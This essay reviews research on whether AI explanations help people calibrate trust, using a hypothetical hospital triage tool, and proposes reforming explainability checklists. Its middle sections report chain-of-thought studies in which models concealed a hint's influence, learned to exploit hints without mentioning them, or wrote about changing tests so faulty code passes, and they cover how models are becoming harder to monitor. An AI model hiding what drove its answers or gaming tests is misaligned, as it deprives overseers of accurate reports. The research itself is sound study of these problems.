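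The experiment's results are consistent with evidence protecting people from persuasive explanations, but they cannot establish it, because every group had the evidence. A fair test would need a fourth group that received explanations but no documents. Participants also knew that the documents were reasonably reliable, which people searching the web cannot assume. Because participants did not know where the documents came from, some looked for other signs of quality and gave more credit to passages that contained statistics.

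Explanations did make people less likely to open all the evidence. Of those without explanations, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that had them. Reading a good summary instead of two documents is efficient, and here it did no measurable harm. But Warren and colleagues had checked the explanations and edited some of them. If a nurse read the triage model's paragraph instead of the patient's notes, nobody would have checked it first for confidently stated mistakes.

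People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). These correlations are small, with trust accounting for about 7% of the variation in how often people used explanations and 8% in how often they used evidence. They also don't show whether trust affected what people used or the reverse. People who trusted the system may have felt little need to check it, as one participant implied by writing that they "didn't trust it so had to check". Or people who checked may have lost trust because they found that half the verdicts were wrong, in which case their lower trust was better calibrated.

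How an interface displays sources can affect what people do without affecting how much trust they report. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with an AI assistant that cited web pages. Depending on the group, the sources appeared in a list that users had to open, in cards that popped up under the cursor, at the foot of each response, or in a sidebar next to the relevant text. The displays made no significant difference to trust, confidence or perceived transparency. People in all four groups moved the cursor over many citations but read few of the cited pages. The assistant showed them about 26 citations, and the group averages ranged from one to five reading sessions.

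The sidebar did seem to help people handle many sources. Based on the published estimates, its users' essays scored higher for critical thinking than those of people who had to open the list once there were more than very roughly 20 citations, and lower when there were fewer. However, a language model graded the essays, and good marks for combining sources do not show that the writers could recognise a false claim. All four groups had sources, so the experiment also cannot show how much sources help compared with having none.

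*PaperTrail* (2026) reports a clearer difference between trust and reliance. The researchers built an interface that breaks a model's answer about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants reported 0.44 standard deviations less trust in the language model when they used this interface than when they used an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that people may have become more sceptical of the model while finding the interface reassuring.

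### Honest labels and cited clues

Explanations inform readers better when they disclose what is wrong with an answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer from them. Crowd workers saw pairs of answers to the same question, one designed to be better, and said which they trusted more. They then judged the same pairs again with explanations. For example, the better answer came with a list of supporting passages, while the weaker one carried a notice that it had no traceable origin or covered only one aspect of the topic.

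Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%) without explanations and in 165 (55%) with them. This is a large improvement in how well trust followed quality, and most of the other experiments found no comparable improvement. But the explanations were always true, and some simply stated what was wrong with the answer. Łajewska and Balog did not test the effect of attaching a false notice to the better answer. If false notices had moved as many judgements in the wrong direction, the result would show that people believe labels, which helps only if somebody makes sure the labels are true.

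The study also had only 21 participants for its 300 comparisons, and six of them made 180 of the judgements. Workers often commented that they preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

Explanations may also help when they cite evidence from the question itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports a 12% increase in appropriate switching for explanations that cite specific clues. The result comes from a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built by different people. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two agents, and then chose a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end. Choosing one of their two agents at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

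The 12% is only an association. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, and they acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes. An agent that quoted the right clue may have been a better agent, or the question may have been easier. Explanations also played a small part in the teams' success. When teams revised an answer, the researchers attributed the decision to an explanation in 4.4% of cases, to agreement between the agents in 54.8%, and to the players' own knowledge in 35.0%.

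In the tournament, the best predictors of a right answer were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was, both as rated by a language model. Players were drawn to more superficial features, such as quotation marks and words shared with the question. In lens model terms, they gave too much weight to weak cues. Support from specific evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both right answers and players' choices.

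Teams also got better at picking the right agent when the two disagreed, with their success rate rising from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Players saw the same agents succeed and fail round after round, so the improvement may owe more to those records than to anything the agents wrote about their answers. A person who asks a chatbot one medical question does not get to see such a record.

### Finding mistakes in displayed reasoning

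Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the steps are visible, a reader can check them for mistakes. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested how well people do this with reasoning in six formats. The plainest was an ordinary chain of thought. Others began with a plan, divided the problem into smaller problems, or applied a general template. The researchers generated reasoning that led to correct answers and planted a single mistake, such as a wrong calculation, in some of it. They then asked 50 people to find the faulty step.

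| Format | Preferred it overall | Located the planted mistake | Saw a mistake in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Smaller problems in sequence | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which formats helped them. The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating mistakes. Participants most often chose the sequence of smaller problems as best for locating mistakes and for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms.

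There are too few data to be sure of the exact order of the formats, since each person examined each format only once and the researchers planted mistakes in factual questions for only two of them. The high score for ordinary chains of thought still shows that people can catch some mistakes in a model's reasoning when asked to look. This is easier than catching them in everyday use, where nobody warns a busy reader that there may be a mistake, and the mistake may be an omission rather than a faulty line.

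Finding a bad step also may not show that the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which the correctness of a model's reasoning trace was only loosely related to the correctness of its answer. A nurse who finds a wrong calculation in the triage model's reasoning has good reason to look at the patient again, but the recommended level may still be right. Flawless steps may also precede a wrong level, which is more dangerous.

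Most users do not see a model's full reasoning trace. Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead. A summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out errors or strange turns in the reasoning. Its usefulness as evidence therefore depends on how well it reflects the trace, as well as on the trace itself.

### Does written reasoning report what produced the answer?

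Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reprints Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (how sensible it seems to people) and its utility (how well it helps them do something). The planted-mistake experiment tested a kind of utility. It could not test faithfulness, because people can check whether each step follows from the last without learning whether the model used those steps.

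Readers seem unable to tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rated one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for reasoning traces. Yet the one-sided explanations were the least likely to describe how the AI reached its answer, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after DeepSeek R1 had answered. Palod and colleagues also summarise work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones when they saw them in isolation.

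Researchers test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. A model that switches to C on a chemistry question but cites only facts about chemistry has left out the probable reason for its choice.

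Some switches would have happened without the hint, so the researchers have to allow for them. Suppose that on a test with four options per question, a model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions after the hints are added, and to one of the two remaining options on 80. The hint didn't cause those 80 switches, which average 40 per option. This suggests that about 40 of the 200 switches to the hinted option would have happened anyway, and that the hint caused about 160. If the model mentions the hint in its reasoning in 40 cases, it disclosed the hint's influence about 25% of the time.

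Chen and colleagues used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic. Averaged across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint's influence in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning. This makes it more worrying that, as Steyvers and colleagues found, longer explanations raise confidence.

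Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding a model for right answers made its reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure. When they rewarded models in training for wrong answers that a hint pointed to, the models learned to exploit the hint almost every time and rarely mentioned it.

These rates apply only to cases in which an artificial hint changed the answer, and most of the failures were omissions, so they do not mean that three-quarters of what Claude wrote about its reasoning was false. Multiple-choice questions may also make omission easy, because a model can often choose an option without working through the steps. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out a long calculation, the written steps have to contain more of what produced the answer. Both models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems,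 but it remains important that fluent and detailed reasoning can omit the decisive influence.

A hospital could run the same kind of test on its triage model. It could add a sentence to 500 patients' records saying that a senior doctor expects level 4, then count how many triage levels change. If the model moved 60 patients from level 3 to level 4 but its explanations mentioned only their pulse and temperature, those explanations would be unfaithful. A nurse could not detect this from the screen, because she would see only one record and an explanation that fit it.

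### What monitors can learn from reasoning

Written reasoning can still be valuable evidence for someone who does not take it at face value. Developers use automated monitors, often other language models, to check AI agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If an agent writes that it will change a test so that its faulty program passes, the monitor can detect a problem that might not be apparent from the finished program.

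Such monitoring is more convincing when it finds a problem than when it doesn't, since the hint experiments show how easily a model can leave things out of its reasoning. A patient or nurse usually sees the reasoning as reassurance that an answer is sound, and it is weaker evidence for that than for a problem.

How useful a model's written reasoning is to monitors also depends on how developers build the model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures. One is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, because a model that doesn't need the written steps can do important reasoning without writing it down. The other is how well it can control the content of its reasoning when told to, because a model with that skill could leave incriminating reasoning out of what it writes.

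Models became better at solving problems without written reasoning as their basic training made them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls the measures of these two abilities imperfect, and neither shows that a model is hiding anything. But the training that makes models more capable also makes them better at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend in its tests of models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible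 to monitor are weakening.

A good result on a faithfulness test may therefore no longer hold once the hospital's vendor replaces the model behind the triage tool. A more capable model may make better recommendations but give reasons that are less closely connected to them. The explanations on the nurse's screen would look the same or better, so the hospital would have to repeat the test with each new version to detect the change.

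## When does an explanation work as good evidence?

An explanation is good evidence when it would have looked different if the answer were wrong, and when its reader can notice the difference without redoing the whole task. An explanation that fails either test can still raise trust. The remedy depends on why it fails, since better explanation software won't help a nurse who never reads the tool's reasons, and training her to read them is pointless if those reasons don't describe how the tool works.

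### Explanations that do not depend on the model

Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier's answer. Developers often judged these methods by how sensible the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not depend on appearance.

One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explained its learning should change. The other test trains a network on images with shuffled labels. That network can only memorise the labels and does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

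Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model or training data. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird", regardless of how the network reached that answer.

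The maps from some methods changed in ways that people could easily miss. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the bird was still visible in the map from a method called integrated gradients, but the map now differed from the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a similar result, in which many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that could only guess.

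Researchers still use these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new design of image classifier, and its maps did change with the weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition, but passing it is not sufficient, because a method could respond to every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. A triage vendor could run the same test by attaching its explanation software to a copy of the model with random weights. If the software still cited low oxygen and old age for the patients who looked sickest, its explanations would reflect medical common sense rather than the model.

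An attribution can also describe the model correctly but mislead people about the world. The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) raises the problem of suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no statistical relationship with the outcome but that a model needs to perform at its best. Suppose an oxygen sensor reads too low when patients' fingers are cold, and finger temperature depends only on the weather. The sensor shows *m* = *o* − *c*, where *o* is the true oxygen level and *c* is the error due to cold. A good model learns to add the error back, since *m* + *c* = *o*.

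Finger temperature doesn't indicate illness here, but the model would perform worse without it. A common test of faithfulness is to remove an input and check whether performance falls, so an attribution that gave finger temperature a large weight would pass. A nurse who read that attribution might wrongly conclude that cold fingers indicate illness or that the tool was broken. To detect this problem, the vendor would have to ask nurses what they infer from the tool's stated reasons and compare their answers with what the model does.

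### Readers who respond to the presence of reasons

Some readers take any explanation as a sign that a system is competent. This would explain why empty explanations earned about as much trust as real ones in the small nutrition study. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgement as people make a decision. Doctors use forms of it such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

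In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Most of them had help from a simulated AI system. Two ordinary designs showed the system's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a notice when the system was unsure. Three other designs forced people to think by making them click to see the suggestion, choose an answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

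The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary ones, but people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. If a hospital let its nurses vote on the triage screen, they might therefore choose the design that reduced overreliance least.

The forcing designs have drawbacks besides dissatisfaction. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that they also made people follow fewer correct suggestions. Suppose a forced pause leads nurses to reassess 12 more patients in every 100, and the tool had been correct for 8 of them. If the nurses' own assessments are right 70% of the time, 8.4 of the 12 would get the right level instead of 8, which is a very small gain for 12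 extra assessments.

Researchers can find out whether people respond to the content of an explanation by giving some of them a meaningless one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed such a comparison from Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the system raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Both gains may simply have come from people deferring more to a system that was far better at the task. A hospital could run a similar test in a simulation by swapping the reasons given for the system's recommendations between patients at the same triage level. If the nurses accepted just as many recommendations after the swap, they were not using the content of the reasons.

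### Answers that readers cannot check

An explanation may give even an attentive reader no way to tell whether the answer is right. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a way out. Someone who sees only this answer must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, if a system says that 17 × 24 is 408 because 340 + 68 is 408, anyone who can multiply 17 by 20 and by 4 can check the answer.

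Whether an explanation lets a reader check the system's answer depends on the task as well as the type of explanation. Fok and Weld compare two systems that highlight passages of text. One gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that confirms it. The other classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. To find that out, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the system was supposed to help with.

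Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of these, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did better, but they had also done so without explanations. In the remaining five results, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and people and AI together did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so hindsight may have influenced them.

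Explanations that let people check a system's answers can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a system that identifies images correctly only 10% of the time but lets people recognise exactly when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept those correct answers and identify the remaining images themselves, which raises their accuracy to 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82%.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider this kind of checking more important than faithfulness. The working for 17 × 24 proves the answer even if the system found the answer another way. Unfaithful reasoning from a language model is therefore harmless when the reader can confirm every step and the steps establish the answer, but it matters when the reader has to take the steps as a report of what the model did.

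Few consequential decisions can be proved correct in advance. The triage tool estimates what will happen to a patient, and its explanation can't prove that estimate right. The tool can give sensible reasons for the wrong triage level or odd reasons for the right one, so the nurse still has to assess the patient from scratch. But she can check the entries the recommendation is based on and catch mistakes such as an age typed as 18 instead of 81.

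### Checking that costs more than it saves

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often overrely on AI because they weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and decide not to check. They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies.

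Highlighting the system's route made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and seems to have made people's answers more accurate. Following the highlighted route through a small maze takes almost as much work as solving it, but in a large maze it takes much less.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people overrelied more than when it was drawn on the maze, and about as much as with no explanation. The list contained the same information but took much longer to check. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

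Another experiment varied the reward for each correct maze between 1 cent and 50 cents, and people overrelied on the system less when the reward was higher. A rough calculation suggests why. If the system is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit, checking earns an average of 10 extra cents per maze at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower. At the experiments' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 10 cents would pay for 30 seconds of work and 0.2 cents for about half a second.

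These experiments give the best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without any forcing. But Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the explanations so that a right answer always came with an unbroken route and a wrong one always came with a route through a wall. The cue was perfect, and only the effort needed to read it varied. If the triage tool's reasons looked much the same for right and wrong levels, making them quicker to read would not have the same effect, and nurses would become confident sooner without good grounds. A hospital should first measure whether careful readers with unlimited time can detect errors from the reasons, and then how well they can do it during a busy shift.

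### Differences between readers

Readers also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people with a greater need for cognition benefited more from cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to change the effect of explanations in large mazes but found no evidence that it did.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, report that the same explanation can have opposite effects on people low and high in need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They combined data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications with an AI system's help. Some had seen local explanations, which showed how much each fact about the applicant counted, and others had seen more general descriptions of the model's behaviour. When the system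 was wrong and reported low confidence, local explanations were associated with less copying of its answers among people low in need for cognition (11%, compared with 28% for general descriptions) and more among people high in it (24%, compared with 17%).

One possible reason is that people who like to think are better at finding merit in an argument. But the evidence for the reversal is thin, because it rests on 133 decisions and only just reaches statistical significance. The published statistical model also implies much higher rates of copying, at least for job applications, with a fall from about 81% to 62% in one group and a rise from about 67% to 80% in the other. Because everyone saw some explanation, the comparison cannot show whether either kind was better than none. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a study by the same researchers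 of 288 people doing a loan task, found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait. Given this evidence, a hospital would be unwise to tailor explanations to its nurses' personalities.

Expertise might matter more, since an expert can compare reasons with what she knows. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who mark arousals, the brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing sleep disorders, in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. An AI system suggested where arousals began, either with explanations and confidence scores or without them. On a ten-point scale, the experts rated their trust in the system at 8.8 on average with explanations and 7.3 without. They rated their confidence in their own unaided scoring at 8.4.

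Whether the experts' accuracy also rose depends on the standard they are judged against. Kraft and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of marked events that are real with the share of real events that were marked. The table compares the experts' annotations with those from the clinic whose data trained the system.

| When the system's help arrived | Explanations | Experts with AI (F1) | AI alone (F1) | Ratio |
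|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| After unaided scoring | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| After unaided scoring | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Measured by the ratio of the experts' score to the AI system's score, explanations improved performance by about 18% on average, and by about 30% when the experts used the system to review their own scoring. But each row comes from a different patient's recording. When the experts had the system's help from the start, their own score was lower with explanations, and the ratio rose only because the system did worse on that recording. Dividing by the system's score is a fair correction if recordings that are hard for the system are equally hard for people, but nobody knows whether they are.

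The benefit of AI help disappeared when Kraft and colleagues used a consensus of several experts as the standard. The experts' average F1 score stayed at 0.57 when they reviewed their work with the system's help, with or without explanations. They found more of the real arousals (84% instead of 69%) but also marked more false ones. The consensus slightly favours unaided scoring, because it draws on the same experts' unaided marks. Even so, the two results together suggest that the system did more to align the experts' scoring with the clinic's habits than to make it more accurate. Explanations made no significant difference on the total number of arousals, the measure that matters most for diagnosis.

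The explanations also roughly doubled the time the task took, partly because the study required the experts to engage with them. All eight experts said the explanations helped them check the system's suggestions. One estimated that the system had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but that expert's false marks, judged against the consensus standard, rose from 156 to 236 with the system's help. With only eight participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it shows that experts, too, can come to trust a system more without becoming clearly more accurate.

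### How much an explanation could be worth

Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible. Guo and colleagues offer a standard from decision theory, which values information by how much it improves a decision's expected results.

Suppose 20 of every 100 patients need urgent care, and each correct decision about urgency earns one point. Someone who knew only this proportion would do best by calling nobody urgent, and would score 80. An ideal decision-maker, who knew exactly how every detail in a patient's record relates to the outcome, might score 92. An explanation could therefore add at most 12 points on this task. If the record hardly helped even the ideal decision-maker, no explanation would be worth testing.

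However, an ideal decision-maker, who already makes perfect use of the record and the tool's recommendation, would not gain those points from the explanation. The tool computes its reasons from the record and the recommendation, so the reasons add no new information. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation does not raise the ideal decision-maker's expected score. It can help only people who make imperfect use of the record and the recommendation, for instance because they lack time or skill. Anyone who expects an explanation to help should therefore be able to say what its readers are failing to notice.

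The next step is to measure how many of the 12 points nurses already gain without explanations. If they score 84 without them, 8 points remain. If explanations then raise their score to 86, that is a quarter of the possible improvement. The calculation also has to include what nurses can see but the record omits, such as a patient's grey skin, or it will set the ceiling too low.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, which left plenty of room to improve. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on the sentiment of reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted that result from a small pilot without explanations.

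Readers sometimes fail to extract the information an explanation contains. In another test, a language model stood in for human auditors, who had to judge whether a classifier had been trained on toxic comments. A description of three of the classifier's internal features contained nearly all the useful information, but raised the simulated auditors' accuracy by only about 2 points.

Focusing on expected results also changes what counts as a mistake. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and follows a system that is right 99.999% of the time. When the system errs, following it counts as overreliance under the usual measure, even though it was the best policy. They propose judging reliance by whether the system was *expected* to do better than the person, given what the person knew.

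Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld about verification, arguing that an explanation can be useful without letting anyone verify the answer. A nurse who learns that the triage tool is unreliable for children still can't tell whether it is right about a particular child, but she has reason to give more weight to her own observations. The two positions are closer than they look, because Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and require the person and the system together to do better than either alone, which is harder than improving decisions. In terms of Bayes' theorem, a route through a maze is a cue that never accompanies a wrong answer. A weaker cue can still improve decisions, provided that people know how much weight to give it.

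### The case for giving up on calibration by explanation

Afroogh and colleagues think that the effort to calibrate users' trust with explanations has failed and that reforming it would add to the confusion. They argue that a faithful explanation of a complex model is too complicated for users, while one that users can follow leaves out or distorts what the model does. Their evidence includes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

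They propose that experts test systems and certify the results, much as doctors safely prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. They criticize only after-the-fact explanations of opaque models, not models simple enough to read directly. They accept that after-the-fact explanations can help developers find faults.

The maze experiments are a counterexample to the general claim. A line through a maze is easy to follow, and it can expose a wrong answer without describing how the system works. The dilemma applies when the reader needs to know how the model works, but people deciding whether to accept one answer often need only a way to test it. Explanations of the model itself have also reduced unwarranted trust, as when students saw that a classifier was relying on the snow behind a husky.

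A certificate can justify using the triage tool, but it doesn't help the nurse find wrong recommendations. Feature attributions haven't helped her much either, and Afroogh and colleagues are probably right to expect little from them on a task as uncertain as triage. The vendor might do better to flag entries that contradict each other, such as an age of 18 beside a history of dementia, because the nurse can check those in seconds by looking at the patient.

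## What should trustworthy-AI checklists do with explainability?

Checklists should stop scoring explainability alongside accuracy. They should instead record what each explanation is evidence for and, separately, what reasons an institution owes to the people it makes decisions about. The voluntary guidelines mostly list explainability as one quality among several. This does little harm when developers use the list only as a reminder of what to consider, but it does harm when a buyer scores each quality and adds up the scores.

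### A scorecard that favours the worse tool

Suppose a hospital scores three triage tools from 0 to 10 on four qualities, including accuracy and explainability. The accuracy score is the number of patients in ten for whom the tool recommends the right triage level. A plain tool and an annotated tool run the same model, but the annotated one also displays polished reasons for its recommendations. The third tool, a cheap rival, runs a worse model but displays equally polished reasons. The plain tool gets 2 for explainability because its manual describes in general terms how it works.

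| | Plain tool | Annotated tool | Cheap rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Security | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Explainability | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total (of 40)** | **24** | **30** | **28** |
| Patients given the right level, per 100 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 64.7 |

The last row assumes that nurses behave as in the earlier worked example, where seeing reasons made them accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. The annotated tool outscores the plain tool even though patients do slightly worse with it. The rival scores four points higher than the plain tool, even though 17.5 fewer patients in every 100 get the right level.

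Adding scores sets an exchange rate between qualities, even if the hospital didn't intend one. Here, a vendor gains six points by displaying reasons, as many as it would gain by raising accuracy from 20% to 80%. If the hospital gave accuracy three times the weight of the other entries, the plain tool and the rival would only tie, at 40 points out of 60. Requiring at least 75% accuracy would exclude the rival. Under either change, the annotated tool would still beat the plain one, as it does whenever explainability has any weight.

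NIST's remark about the weakest characteristic could be read as suggesting that each tool be judged by its lowest score, but that gives a worse result. The plain tool would score 2, the rival 6 and the annotated tool 7.

A total can even rise when an explanation reveals a fault. Suppose the plain tool's vendor adds faithful reasons, and these show that the tool lowers its risk estimates for patients from poor postcodes. The hospital cuts the fairness score from 7 to 3 and raises explainability from 2 to 8. The total rises from 24 to 26, even though the hospital has just learned that the tool is unfair.

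Roger Mayer, who helped develop the model of ability, benevolence and integrity, has since worked on a more careful scorecard. Singh and Mayer's *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* combines those three dimensions with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in a grid of twelve cells. Each cell has questions about an AI system in use, such as one that helps a bank decide on mortgages. The transparency questions include whether applicants can understand the criteria for a decision, whether what the system reveals helps or misleads them, and whether it reveals its reasoning clearly and completely.

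These questions are better than a box for "explains its decisions" because a misleading explanation would fail them. Singh and Mayer also assess the bank and its software together, so they can ask about benevolence without attributing good will to a program. They show that even here, benevolence and integrity do not always go together. If the system favoured married applicants, a married couple who opposed such discrimination might think it benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity.

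But Singh and Mayer propose that assessors can measure trustworthiness by summing the results across rows or columns. I think the questions are more useful without these totals. A bank could make up for poor data with clearly stated criteria, because both count toward the row for ability. None of the twelve cells includes a question about error rates. Their model, like the 1995 one, also defines trustworthiness as a perception, so a high total could mean only that people think well of the system.

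### Properties, evidence and duties

The entries on a typical checklist are of three different kinds, and a checklist works better if it keeps them apart.

| Kind of entry | Question | Examples for the triage tool | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | What is the tool like? | Accuracy, fairness, security | A measured value and the minimum acceptable |
| Evidence | How does anyone know? | Tests, audits, explanations | Which property it bears on, and how often it misleads |
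| Duty | What does someone owe the people affected? | Notice that the hospital uses a tool, reasons, a way to contest a level | Who owes it, and whether they have done it |

Evidence should change how sure the hospital is about a property such as accuracy, but it shouldn't earn points of its own on the checklist. If a vendor tests a tool on 100 patients and it is right for 80, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. If it is right for 8,000 of 10,000, the range shrinks to between about 79% and 81%. The larger test doesn't make the tool more accurate, but it gives the hospital better grounds for relying on the tool. Similarly, an explanation that reveals the use of postcodes doesn't change the tool, but it should lower the hospital's estimate of the tool's fairness.

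Checklists should treat duties separately because good performance elsewhere cannot make up for neglecting them. If a hospital owes patients honest reasons for their triage levels, it still owes them those reasons when the tool is right for 99 patients in 100. People who think reasons have moral value in themselves should prefer a separate duty to a score, since a vendor can offset a low explainability score with a high security score. The duty also falls on someone who can carry it out, usually the hospital, and not on the model.

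Some entries belong under more than one heading. A log of the tool's recommendations is evidence about its accuracy, and correcting the mistakes found in the log is a duty. Reasons can be evidence for a nurse and also something the hospital owes a patient. An entry can appear twice without confusion as long as the claim is different each time. People may still find these headings as hard to apply as the seven European requirements.

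The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's distinction between intended, embodied and realised values, used in a review of AI ethics papers by Mehrotra and colleagues, helps in filling in the entries. Intended values are what designers aim for, embodied values are what they build into the system, and realised values are what happens in practice. A vendor may intend the reasons its system gives to help nurses catch errors, and may build a display to do this, yet the nurses may catch no more errors than before. Most explainability boxes record only the intention or the display.

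### One row, rewritten

A conventional checklist might include the question "Does the system explain its recommendations to users?" The vendor of the annotated tool would answer yes. The row below replaces that question, using invented results.

| Field | Entry for the annotated tool |
|---|---|
| Claim the explanation supports | The recommendation rests on correctly entered patient data |
| For whom | Triage nurses who have a minute or two per patient |
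| Test of faithfulness | Changing a cited entry moved the estimated risk as the reason implied in 940 of 1,000 old records; the reasons also changed when testers scrambled the model's weights |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 100 of 200 without reasons, 70 of 200 with them |
| Right recommendations accepted | 640 of 800 without reasons, 632 of 800 with them |
| What it does not support | That the level is right when the data are right, or that the tool is fair |
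| Valid until | The vendor changes the model or the display |

The claim is deliberately narrow because the data are the part of a recommendation that nurses can check. A vendor would need to do more testing to support a broader claim.

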